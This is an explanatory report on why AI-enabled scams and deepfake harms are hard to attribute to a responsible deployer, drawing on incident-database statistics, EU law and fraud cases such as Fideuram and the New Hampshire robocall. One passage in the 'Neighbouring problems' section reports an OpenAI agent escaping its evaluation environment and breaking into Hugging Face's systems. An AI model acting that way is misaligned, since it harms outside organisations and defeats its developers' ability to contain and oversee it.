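# Why many AI harms cannot be traced to a responsible deployer

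## What it takes to trace an AI harm to a person

Criminals use AI to run scams, blackmail people and make sexual images of them without their consent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such cases as well documented, though systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. Many involve deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered images, videos or audio recordings that show real people doing or saying things they did not. Courts and regulators mostly act on a particular person or company, as when a judge orders a defendant to pay or an agency orders a company to change its product. That requires attribution, meaning a link from the harmful output back to its source, which may be a model, an account or a person.

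In January 2023, a man claiming to be a lawyer called an elderly couple in Canada and told them that their son, Benjamin Perkin, had killed an American diplomat in a car accident and was in jail. He then put someone they took to be Benjamin on the line, who said that he loved them and needed money. A few hours later the supposed lawyer called again and asked for 21,000 Canadian dollars (about 15,400 US dollars) before a court date that day. The parents found the call odd, but they got cash from several banks and sent it through a bitcoin terminal. The real Benjamin phoned that night for a casual chat. According to The Washington Post's *They thought loved ones were calling for help* (2023), the family reported the fraud to Canada's federal authorities but never got the money back.

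Press reports described the voice as a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made from a recording of a person to sound like them. The case is incident 492 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI. The entry, *Canadian Parents Tricked out of Thousands Using Their Son's AI Voice*, lists both the developer and the deployer of the system as "Unknown". Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, use the case as an example of incidents where neither the developer nor the deployer is identified, though they number it 446. Similar scams have continued since. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025) describes a mother who paid bail for a daughter who was not in trouble, and its *AI Voice Cloning Scams Cause Major Financial Losses in the US* (2026) describes the same trick as a continuing source of losses.

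### Five questions

"Nobody knows who did it" covers at least five separate gaps in what the Perkins and the police could find out:

1. Did the caller use AI at all?
2. Which model made the voice?
3. Which account, or which downloaded copy, ran that model?
4. Which person was using it?
5. Can anyone reach that person and make them pay?

An answer to one of these does not answer the next.

Even whether AI was used is less settled in the Perkin case than the headlines suggest. The evidence for it is how the voice sounded to two frightened people. Cloning Perkin's voice was certainly feasible, because he had posted YouTube videos about snowmobiling, and Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, told the Post that thirty seconds of audio would be enough. But the article mentions no recording of the call that an expert could examine, and a human impostor can also fool a parent. Ruth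 Card, a 73-year-old in Saskatchewan who nearly paid a caller posing as her jailed grandson, later said that the story was not very convincing but did not need to be.

A recording might not have settled it either. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) warns that a detection tool's output may not be enough on its own to state as fact that AI made something. The guide also stresses that the database collects documented allegations and does not rule on every factual claim, so an entry is weaker evidence than a court's finding.

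If AI did make the voice, the second question is which model was used, and therefore who the developer was, meaning the person or organisation that built the AI model or system. By early 2023 a scammer could choose among many cheap online tools. The Post describes one company, ElevenLabs, whose service cost between nothing and 330 dollars a month, but the article does not connect its software with the Perkin call. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess a developer from the style of an output or from how widely people use a product. This sound advice leaves the developer field empty in many cases. Even the right name would not have helped the Perkins much, because a developer's name does not identify which of its customers made the voice.

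How fully anyone can answer the third question depends on where the model ran. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers and users reach it through an account, so the provider can keep records. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run the model on their own machine. The two categories overlap, because some companies host open-weight models for paying customers, who also have accounts. But when a scammer runs a downloaded copy at home, no provider is involved and there is no account to look up. Misuse of open-weight models is harder both to prevent and to trace, according to a summary of the international safety report in the IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

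Records help only if somebody can find the right one. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes why this is difficult for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending messages, browsing websites or making calls. The victim sees what the agent does and perhaps the phone number or address it uses, while the company hosting the model sees only the requests arriving from an account. The victim usually does not know which company to complain to, and even the right company has no efficient way to find the session in question among the many running at that moment. A hosted voice service is probably in much the same position, because it logs what its customers typed but cannot see whom they telephoned.

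Identifying the account does not answer the fourth question, which person was using it. An account is a login and often a means of payment, and neither has to belong to the person using the account. Chocron and colleagues designed a method for finding the account behind an agent. They leave identifying the person to investigators, who can request the account holder's details through legal process.

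Police can also identify a suspect without learning about the model. If they trace the money and arrest the man who emptied the bitcoin wallet, they may still have no idea what software produced the voice, or whether he was the one who used it. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary methods, which combine platform records, financial trails and court orders, are good enough for individual incidents, but they object that every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations. Eva Velasquez, who investigated consumer fraud for 21 years at the San Diego District Attorney's Office, similarly told the Post that police departments assign staff to cases they can solve, and that a voice-scam victim with a small loss often has almost nothing to give them.

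Will Maxson of the US Federal Trade Commission told the Post that a voice scammer could be using a phone anywhere in the world, which makes it hard even to work out which agency has jurisdiction. If investigators do identify the caller, he may live in a country that will not extradite him, or he may have spent the money. Lawyers call wrongdoers judgment-proof when no judgment against them can produce payment, because they are unknown, out of reach or without assets. Which of these applied made no practical difference to the Perkins, and Benjamin Perkin said there was no insurance either.

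Ruth Card was able to keep her money without anyone finding the scammer who had phoned her. She and her husband had withdrawn 3,000 Canadian dollars at one bank branch and gone to a second for more. The manager there knew nothing about the caller, the model or the account, but he took them into his office and told them that another customer had received a similar call with a faked voice.

### Two meanings of "deployer"

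Much of the writing on AI accountability depends on the word "deployer", which the incident database and European law use differently. The database uses it broadly, to mean the person or organisation that put the AI system to the use that caused the harm. Atherton and McGregor include anyone who selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system in the real world, and their examples include employers, schools and attackers. Richards and colleagues quote an older version of the definition, which covered those "responsible for the intelligent system when it is deployed". A scammer fits both versions, but only the older one raises the question of what "responsible" means.

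A record's deployer field can be filled in even when nobody knows who the people were. Under the current guide, editors should stop entering "Unknown" and enter a role such as "scammers" where the evidence supports one.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is narrower. Article 3(4), in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a deployer as any person, company, public authority or other body "using an AI system under its authority", except where the use is part of "a personal non-professional activity". The Commission's original proposal used the term "user" instead. According to Yesiltuna (2026), the European Parliament introduced "deployer" as a more precise term, and some proposals in its committees would have included personal activities in the definition.

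A scammer easily meets the first half of that definition. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), having authority over a system means taking responsibility for the decision to use it and for how it is used. This doesn't require technical control, so a caller who types a script into someone else's voice tool has authority over it. An online platform that only passes the result along has no such authority and is not a deployer under the EU AI Act.

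The first difficulty is the EU AI Act's exception for personal, non-professional use, since people covered by it are not deployers. On one reading, the members of a gang that phones parents for a living are deployers on two grounds. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat any activity as professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it, as these gang members do. The guidelines add that criminal activities cannot be purely personal, even if the offender neither seeks nor makes any money. The second ground would also cover a malicious caller acting alone.

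The opposite reading relies on the wording of the definition, which mentions neither crime nor profit. "Professional" ordinarily suggests a lawful trade or occupation. The law firm Freshfields describes deployers as organisations and says that the Act strictly limits the concept to professional use. Freshfields does not discuss criminals, but a defence lawyer could use that description to argue that defrauding pensioners is not a profession. A lesser argument is that the Commission's remark about crime concerns Article 2(10), which exempts "purely personal" use, while the definition in Article 3(4) does not include the word "purely".

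For a gang, the first reading seems much stronger, because regular income alone is enough. A lone offender who makes no money is harder to classify. The European Commission lists individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media among the uses outside the Act, and it does not mention crime there. Read with the 2025 guidelines, this probably means that the Act covers a criminal prank but not a lawful one. However, both sets of guidelines are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

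Studies that define "deployer" differently can also reach different conclusions about whether the same incident has a known deployer. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) identified the deployers in 9,001 incidents using the Act's definition rather than the databases' own labels. One reason was an incident in which hackers exploited a Meta AI system and the AI Incident Database listed both the hackers and Meta as deployers.

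### Neighbouring problems

People also sometimes speak of AI harms with "nobody responsible" when investigators have identified the wrongdoer, at least roughly, but cannot reach them. Chocron and colleagues mention a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, for espionage against about thirty targets. Even if investigators firmly identified the group, a target that sued would be unlikely to see a defendant appear in court.

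Responsibility can also be hard to assign when everyone involved is known, because each contributed a part. Richards and colleagues describe an algorithm for predicting sepsis that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could adjust the model themselves. Victims of such a failure have two named organisations to pursue, but must work out how to divide the blame between them. In the same study, incidents with identifiable responsible parties did not show better accountability than the rest, although the researchers caution that their data comes from media reports and does not represent AI harms in general.

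An AI system can also cause harm by doing something nobody asked for or foresaw. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped the closed environment where the company was evaluating it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Identifying OpenAI does not settle whether, or how far, a developer should answer for conduct it never ordered.

This discussion covers only wrongdoers who are unknown, or who are known but cannot be reached. Shared blame and unforeseeable behaviour raise separate legal and moral questions, which would remain even if every culprit could be identified and reached. A single event can still involve more than one of these problems. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began reconstructing what the agent had done, while OpenAI was separately investigating odd activity in its own evaluation. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from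 the attack traffic, and the link emerged only when the two investigations connected.

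## How often the responsible party is unknown

Richards and colleagues found that neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of incidents in the AI Incident Database, or about 90 of 962. They used a copy they downloaded in March 2025, which included 4,743 reports about the incidents, mostly from the press. They classified each incident by the developer and deployer that editors had entered, and counted entries such as "unknown-hacker" as unknown.

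Of these, 80% involved deepfakes, most of them shared anonymously on social media. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, for example, someone used an AI app to turn photos of young girls into nude images. The researchers count 44 attempted or successful scams in the same category, nearly all of them using deepfakes. In one case, scammers allegedly posed as the actor Brad Pitt for 18 months and persuaded a French interior decorator to send them $850,000.

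### When only the deployer is unknown

For a victim who wants to sue whoever did the harm, the most useful figure is the share of incidents with an unknown deployer, whether or not the developer is known. The 9.4% figure is too narrow because it leaves out cases such as a scam call made by an unknown person with a known company's voice tool. By contrast, someone harmed by a police force's faulty software has a known deployer to sue, even if nobody has named the supplier.

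The study's headline percentages imply that the deployer was unknown in between 9.4% and 28.5% of incidents. Both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5% of incidents, only one was known in 19.1%, and neither was known in 9.4%. The low end of the range assumes that when only one party was unknown, it was always the developer, and the high end assumes it was always the deployer.

| Unknown party | Share of the 962 incidents | Approximate number |
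|---|---|---|
| Both developer and deployer | 9.4% | 90 |
| Exactly one of them | 19.1% | 184 |
| Deployer, with or without the developer | 9.4% to 28.5% | 90 to 274 |

The share of incidents with an unknown deployer is probably in the lower part of the range, because developers seem to be unidentified more often than deployers. A news story about a rejected job applicant will usually name the employer but may not name the company that made the software. The developer was unidentifiable in 32% of incidents where an AI system harmed people who had not chosen to use it, such as job applicants.

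The result of any recount would also depend on how it treated vague labels. The AI Incident Database's *Scammers* and *Unknown fraudsters* pages both list incidents whose deployers nobody has named. Since editors are phasing out the plain "Unknown" label, a researcher who searched only for that word would see the share of unknown deployers fall even if no more deployers had been identified.

### Whether a known culprit makes a difference

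Richards and colleagues also analysed 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, that the database's editors had tagged as "responses", meaning official public statements by the developer or deployer. The editors began using this tag in 2023. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 29% of those 48, three times their share of the whole database. Incidents in which one organisation had both built and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of those with a response. The researchers based their finding that identifiable parties did not bring better accountability partly on these figures.

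This is weaker evidence about accountability than it appears. Only five of the 163 tagged reports were the kind of official statement the editors had wanted. Where both parties were unknown, the tagged reports described what victims, schools and legislators did, because there was no company to issue a statement. The 29%, about 14 incidents, therefore measures public reaction. It doesn't show that victims of anonymous deepfakes got more redress than victims of known companies.

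The individual cases are more persuasive. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, the company published a blog post. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, the company that harmed users had both built and deployed the system. Authorities held the company to account in three of these, in some cases under existing trading or data law, while most of the other responses were insubstantial. But when Microsoft harmed another organisation, that organisation opened an official investigation within a month. To hold a company to account, a victim seems to need an applicable law or some power of their own, as well as the name of the responsible party.

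Knowing who operates a system can matter a great deal when regulators already have powers over that operator. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts deepfakes with self-driving cars. After a fatal crash in 2018, Uber immediately suspended all its self-driving operations, and several states investigated. This was possible because a few identifiable companies ran the cars under government permits. Thousands of copies of deepfake software had already spread to anonymous users, and no regulator could recall them.

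Anonymous deepfakes provoked the strongest calls for new law. In 2023, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that fake nude images of its female students had circulated among their classmates. Police investigated but had no images to work from, which made it hard to identify who had made them. A 14-year-old who said she was one of more than 30 victims started a charity and went to Washington with her mother to press for legislation. New Jersey committed to drafting a law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill to criminalise sharing such images without consent. Editors tagged 21 reports about this incident as responses.

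Richards and colleagues think that the victims' lack of recourse drove this reaction. They also point out that lawmakers focused almost entirely on punishing the perpetrator, and that the public debate overlooked how social platforms help hide perpetrators by letting people post under unverifiable pseudonyms. A new criminal offence may deter some people, but it offers little to a victim when nobody can identify the offender.

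### Newer counts

Nobody appears to have repeated the count of unknown parties for the database's newer entries. The closest substitute is the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to sort the same database's incidents by type of risk. In one version, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents attributed to malicious actors, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The 57% figure probably covers only part of 2025, because the implied total of about 1,200 incidents (426 divided by 35%) matches the size the database had reached by October of that year. A later analysis by the Repository found that the share of incidents involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

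These percentages suggest that unknown deployers have become more common in the database since Richards and colleagues downloaded it, but they do not measure the increase, because a malicious deployer may be known. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 109 incidents added to the database between February and April 2026. They include the cases of a former teacher in New Orleans who allegedly made fake nude images of girls, including students, and a co-owner of a Houston gun store who allegedly made such images of a social media influencer. The tracker records whether a human or an AI system mainly caused each harm, but "human" in that field does not mean that anyone identified the person.

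The classifications are also hard to check. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, and eight language models were then compared with the reviewers' agreed answers. On the seven broad types of risk, most models matched those answers about as often as the reviewers had matched each other. But with only ten incidents, one changed answer moves the score by ten percentage points. The jump from 35% to 57% is probably too big to be a classification error, but the pilot cannot show how many of the 426 incidents are in the wrong group.

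Victims' complaints reveal far more cases than news reports do. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%) that its Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2025 mentioned AI. Losses in those complaints came to $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to "distress" scams like the one that caught the Perkins.

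The FBI applies its AI label to any complaint that refers to AI. The label therefore misses people who never realised that a voice or an online adviser was fake, and the FBI believes there are many. It also seems to include people who bought worthless shares in an "AI company" from a scammer who used no AI. Each complaint has just one crime type, yet the breakdown by type adds up to only about 13,500 complaints, so the figures for particular scams may be incomplete.

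Victims can file a complaint whether or not anyone identifies the offender, so the 22,364 complaints are not a count of unknown deployers either. But the incident database is small by comparison. If only a tenth of the complaints described real AI scams by unidentified people, that would be more than 2,200 cases in one year, over twice the number of incidents of every kind that Richards and colleagues studied.

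The true share of unknown culprits is not necessarily far above 9.4%, because harms by known companies also go unrecorded on a large scale. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that a popular chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of them even if it rarely makes things up. Hardly any of those errors will become a database entry, even though the company behind each one is known.

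### How the records distort the share

Almost all the reports in the database are in English. The press also prefers surprising or controversial stories, so a deepfake of a film star is more likely to make the news than a voice-cloning scam that costs a pensioner a few hundred dollars. The database also depends heavily on a few contributors. One of the most prolific told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for reports on an incident when new articles added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time.

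Atherton had been searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and elsewhere in southeastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. Synthetic-media scams were the largest group among the 109 new entries, with 22, and nine of those came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Several dated from 2024, and one, a fake video of the footballer Luka Modrić, from 2023. An apparent rise in scams in early 2026 would therefore partly reflect where one editor had chosen to look.

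Results also depend on what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for a fake cookware giveaway that used deepfakes of Taylor Swift and at least nine other celebrities, however many people it cheated. If each victim counted separately, mass scams by unknown people would make up a much larger share of the total. The OECD uses automated processing of news and includes hazards as well as incidents. It lists about 18,000 entries, while the AI Incident Database had fewer than 1,500 by the end of April 2026.

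Early reporting probably raises the share of incidents in which the responsible party is listed as unknown. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents from the database, covering March 2017 to September 2025, with 1,114 reports. For incidents after 2021, the median delay between the incident and a report was one day. Reporters can seldom identify an anonymous culprit that quickly. If police make an arrest a year later, the entry will change only if someone notices and updates it. Paeth and colleagues add that some facts are permanently lost, for instance when someone destroys the logs, and that the database's core editing method does not explicitly deal with uncertainty. "Unknown" can therefore mean that investigators failed, that they had not yet finished, or that the article did not name the responsible party.

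Self-driving cars are a rare case in which the database can be compared with an official record. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the database's entries for January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match in how they rose and fell.

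The researchers then used each series to assign every month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion" or a stable level of harm. The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or about 0.06. So even where every operator is named and has a permit, a database built from news was almost useless for following the trend, and there is no reason to expect it to do better with anonymous deepfakes.

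Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven, either. Without a count of how many people make them, and how often, a rise in incidents could mean that each use has become more dangerous or just that there is more use. As a stand-in, Abraham and colleagues took the "stars" that users give to projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They added up the stars of eight deepfake projects, halving the weight of each star every 24 months, and adjusted for public attention with Google search data. In outline, their model was:

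log(expected incidents) = log(weighted stars) + *a* + *b* × search interest

The researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the data, then measure the difference between the actual number of incidents and the number the model predicts. That difference rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed higher for all 43 months to the end of the data. The result held when the researchers varied their main settings. But GitHub stars mostly reflect the interest of people who use GitHub, and someone who makes a fake nude with a phone app will probably never leave one. The researchers accept that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk of each use.

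### A study that would give the true rate

To estimate how often the deployer is unknown, researchers need a representative sample of harms and enough time to see how the cases turn out. This is easier than measuring the risk of deepfakes, which requires a count of total use.

Such a study could start with a random sample of fraud and image-abuse complaints to police in one country, including complaints that do not mention AI. Examiners would check any surviving recordings and images for signs of AI, and record the cases they could not decide separately. Researchers would follow every case for perhaps three years, noting at fixed intervals whether anyone had identified the model, the account and the person, and whether the victim had recovered any money. Tracking similar scams that did not use AI would show whether AI makes culprits harder to find, or whether most phone and internet fraudsters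 escape anyway.

A sample of 1,000 confirmed AI cases would be large enough. If the true share were 30%, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. Victims who never go to the police would be harder to count, and the researchers would have to reach them through a household survey. The result would apply only to fraud and image abuse, because biased hiring software and hospital errors rarely appear in police complaints. A single rate for all AI harm would depend mostly on how many cases of each kind the researchers chose to include.

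An easier first step would be to search court records and later news for each of the incidents with an unknown deployer, at most 274, that Richards and colleagues counted. This would show how often the deployer is later identified, which must happen in at least some cases, since police do arrest some deepfake scammers. It would not correct the bias towards newsworthy cases.

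## How deepfake and voice-clone fraudsters stay hidden, and how some are caught

Police seldom identify the person behind a deepfake fraud through the AI tool. Payment and phone records sometimes lead to them, though often only after a long search across several countries. The scammer finds a sample of someone's voice or face, makes the fake, contacts the victim, collects a payment and launders the money. Different businesses hold the records of each stage, which makes the scammer hard to trace. A fraud on the Italian private bank Fideuram in February 2026 is unusually well documented.

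### The fraud on Fideuram

On 23 February, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo, and asking for urgent help with an overseas deal. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), Molesini then took a phone call from fraudsters who had used AI to copy the voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm. Molesini knew the lawyer, Paolo Nastasi, and recognised his voice, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Nastasi knew nothing about the scam. Emails that appeared to come from his firm gave the details of the foreign accounts to pay.

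*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives a fuller account based on a seizure decree from the Court of Milan. Someone posing as a chief executive also sent Fideuram's head of finance a WhatsApp message telling him to expect a request from Molesini. When the request came, he took it as confirmation. Between 23 and 25 February, the bank made eleven transfers worth €95.18 million.

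None of these accounts explains how investigators know the voice was synthetic. As with the Perkins, the public evidence is mainly that the voice convinced someone who knew the real speaker.

### What each stage leaves behind

Almost anyone could have collected a sample of Nastasi's voice. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) points out that people with public careers can be heard in interviews, conference talks and company videos. A video site may log its visitors, but the log will not show which of them was planning a fraud, so if a recording has had thousands of viewers, the log is of little use without a suspect to look for.

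Creating a deepfake or voice clone leaves a useful record only if the scammers used a model hosted by a provider. Even then, investigators have to work out which provider to ask, and none of the reports on Fideuram names a tool.

Messages and calls leave more traces. Every WhatsApp account is tied to a phone number, so Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can match the two. Williams reports that the false Messina wrote from a number that Molesini did not recognise. That number should lead to a phone company, which may have a subscriber's name, but the subscriber may have given false details or live in a country that is slow to help.

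Simona Ragazzi, a judge in Catania who handles the investigation stage of criminal cases, concludes in a set of slides on cybercrime that it is difficult to attribute an offence to an actual person or organisation, because users are anonymous, can easily falsify their identities, and encrypt much of their communication. She adds that the companies holding the evidence operate outside Italy, so Italian investigators depend on their cooperation.

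Bank records are usually better for identifying fraudsters, because banks have a legal duty to check who their customers are. Fideuram's first transfer, of €4.98 million, went to the account of a Portuguese company called Vertentarticulada at Banco BPI. The last four transfers went to a company called Goldspring at the Bank of China in Hong Kong. A company account has named directors and signatories, but criminals often pay other people to open accounts or lend their names. Accurate bank records can then identify only a "money mule", someone who passes on stolen funds and may know very little about the fraud.

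Laundering then spreads the evidence across several countries. The headline of Zazoom Social News' *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026) lists accounts in Malta, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, a Canadian money-transfer platform and two bitcoin wallets. Each company handling the money can see only where a payment came from and where it went next. To follow the money one step further, prosecutors generally have to send a formal request to each country. Those requests can take months, while the transfers take hours or days.

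Criminals commonly convert money to bitcoin to make it harder to trace, according to Il Post. Conversion takes the money out of the banking system, where every account has a name attached, but it also puts the transactions on a public ledger that anyone can use to follow coins between addresses. The addresses carry no names, so investigators follow the coins until they reach a business that knows its customers, such as a currency exchange. In the Fideuram case, that business was an online casino.

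### One suspect in Milan

Investigators traced the converted money to a 48-year-old Israeli man. According to Williams, at least $4,260 of it, about 0.01% of the missing money, seems to have reached him and then gone into an account in his name at the casino Stake.com. Investigators had not yet established whether he controlled the account or what part, if any, he played in the fraud.

Williams adds that a man of the same name appears in US Justice Department records. Israel extradited that man to the United States, where he admitted belonging to a ring that posed as business executives and persuaded employees to wire money for secret deals. In 2018 a court sentenced him to 43 months in prison. Williams rightly says this proves nothing about Fideuram.

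On 26 September, il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reported that Milan prosecutors were formally investigating the man and looking for the rest of the gang. Reports from that month mention no arrest, and none seems to have been made public since. The same prosecutors are investigating two other bank frauds that used cloned voices. A manager at one bank authorised about €24 million in May, and a smaller bank lost about €2 million. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* identifies the victims as Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank. Prosecutors have recovered part of the money in both cases and have so far found no connection between the three frauds.

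Fideuram's staff and its correspondent banks had more success with the money than the police had with the people, mainly because they acted quickly. Banco BPI told Fideuram on 25 February that the transfers looked suspicious. Combining the amounts that Williams takes from the decree shows how much difference a day or two made:

| Date of transfers | Recipients | Sent | Returned or frozen | Missing |
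|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23–24 February | Portuguese companies | €52.6 million | €13.1 million | €39.5 million |
| 25 February | Goldspring, Hong Kong | €42.6 million | €42.6 million | None |

Fideuram got back everything it had sent on the day of the warning. Of the money it had sent on the previous two days, only a quarter was still at Banco BPI. Press reports give slightly different totals. Reuters reports about €53 million recovered and €36 million missing, which leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. Il Giornale puts the amount recovered at €59 million. The decree dates from May, so the September figures may include later recoveries.

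### Three arrests in the $129 million case

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment describing a very similar scheme. They accuse Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of imitating chief executives on calls to employees and asking for help with a confidential transaction (Greig, 2026, *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*). The men allegedly then sent the employees to lawyers at a large international firm, whom they also impersonated. Prosecutors say the three men and their accomplices took about $129 million between 2024 and 2026. No court has yet tried these charges.

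Spanish police arrested Soall on 17 June and Hazan on 5 August, and UK police arrested Sheetrit on 7 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). In November, the United States was still waiting for both countries to extradite them.

The published accounts do not explain what led investigators to the three men, and they do not name an AI tool. Bot Mutiny notes that the Justice Department's announcement refers only to "super intelligence", not to a specific product. Prosecutors may know which product it was, but they don't need to prove it. Each man faces seven counts, three of which concern money laundering. The other charges are wire fraud, identity theft and conspiracy, and none of the offences depends on which software a fraudster used.

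Most of the public evidence is about people and money. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which Soall allegedly used when he played the lawyers. Prosecutors say Hazan, who has a 2008 conviction for conspiracy to commit bank fraud, ran the laundering and once boasted of laundering $400 million since 1994. Investigators could have learned this from a search, a seized phone or a cooperating witness. An AI company's logs would probably not have contained the script or the boast.

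According to *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026), the payments went through at least nine countries: the United States, Spain, Portugal, Greece, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Austria, Slovakia and China. The money then went into cryptocurrency, and the conspirators allegedly shared it out. The scheme clearly resembles the Fideuram fraud, but officials have not publicly connected the two, and the Milan suspect is not one of these three men, who are 41, 42 and 54.

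### A robocall that phone companies traced

Phone records provided the first lead in a New Hampshire case. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in which a voice like Joe Biden's urged them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the call.

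Phone companies can trace a call even when its caller ID is false, because each company knows which one handed it the call. In a method called traceback, the company that delivered the call looks up where it came from, the next company does the same, and so on back to the first one, which has a paying customer. In the United States, an industry body called the Industry Traceback Group coordinates this work, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires phone companies to answer the group's requests within 24 hours.

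In this case the calls had entered the network through Lingo Telecom, whose customer was a Texas business called Life Corporation. New Hampshire's attorney general named both on 6 February, 16 days after the calls. Lingo had given the calls the highest level of caller-ID verification, vouching for the caller's right to use the number. It later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty.

Neither company had thought up the message. Later that month, Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, told NBC News that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid him $150 to make the recording. Kramer then admitted that he was behind the calls. The FCC fined him $6 million, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all state charges.

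This is a rare case in which outsiders also identified the AI tool. Within days of the calls, the voice-security company Pindrop concluded that the audio probably came from ElevenLabs, and press reports said that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible. Carpenter later confirmed that he had used its software. The account records alone would have led to Carpenter, who said he had not known how Kramer would distribute the recording. Investigators would still have needed Carpenter to tell them who hired him.

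The robocall was easier to trace than most scams because Kramer was in the United States and used American businesses to place the calls. Traceback can fail when it leads to a foreign company that won't respond or a customer who signed up under a false name. It doesn't work for calls made within apps such as WhatsApp or Signal, because those calls don't pass through a chain of phone companies.

### Two cases without a public suspect

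In June 2025, someone opened an account on the encrypted messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor used AI-generated voice and text messages to contact at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The following month, the State Department warned its diplomats in a cable that did not identify the impostor. No suspect appears to have been publicly identified since.

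Investigators had very few leads. The impostor apparently obtained no money, so there was no payment to trace, and Signal deliberately keeps very little information about its users. A lack of effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the case must have had a high priority. US intelligence agencies may know more than they have published, particularly if a foreign government was involved.

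A fraud on the British engineering company Arup left a payment trail. An employee in Hong Kong was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction, Il Post recounts, but then joined a video conference where a deepfake of the company's finance chief confirmed it. The employee sent about $25 million, which Hong Kong police said went to five local bank accounts in 15 transfers. Police had arrested nobody when they announced the case in February 2024, and there seems to have been no public report of an arrest since.

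So a payment record doesn't guarantee that investigators will find anyone, even when the loss is enormous and the first accounts are all in one city. The account holders may have been money mules, or the money may have left the accounts before anyone raised the alarm.

| Case | What investigators could follow | Who it led to |
|---|---|---|
| Fideuram, 2026 | Bank transfers and cryptocurrency | One man under investigation, role unproven |
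| New York indictment, 2026 | Not disclosed; many of the charges concern money | Three men arrested, not yet tried |
| New Hampshire robocall, 2024 | Phone company records, then a witness | Steve Kramer, fined but acquitted of state crimes |
| Rubio impersonation, 2025 | A Signal account and messages | Nobody publicly named |
| Arup, 2024 | Transfers to five bank accounts | Nobody publicly named |

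Five well-known cases suggest that investigators rely on much the same records whether or not a scammer used AI, though these cases are not a representative sample. Where the public knows how investigators found a suspect, they started with a payment or a phone call.

### Which victims get an investigation

This kind of tracing takes a lot of work. Prosecutors in Milan worked with colleagues in Lisbon through Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors cooperate across borders, and asked several other countries for help. Seven months after the fraud, they had one suspect. No police force could justify a similar effort for every loss the size of the Perkins'.

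The losses in the New York case are also large. Greig lists losses for six victims, each at least $2.6 million and together about $32 million, a quarter of the alleged total. The victims include two hospitals and a bank, and organisations like these can hire lawyers and preserve their records. Fideuram brought its complaint through a lawyer, and its staff had already persuaded a bank in China to return more than €40 million.

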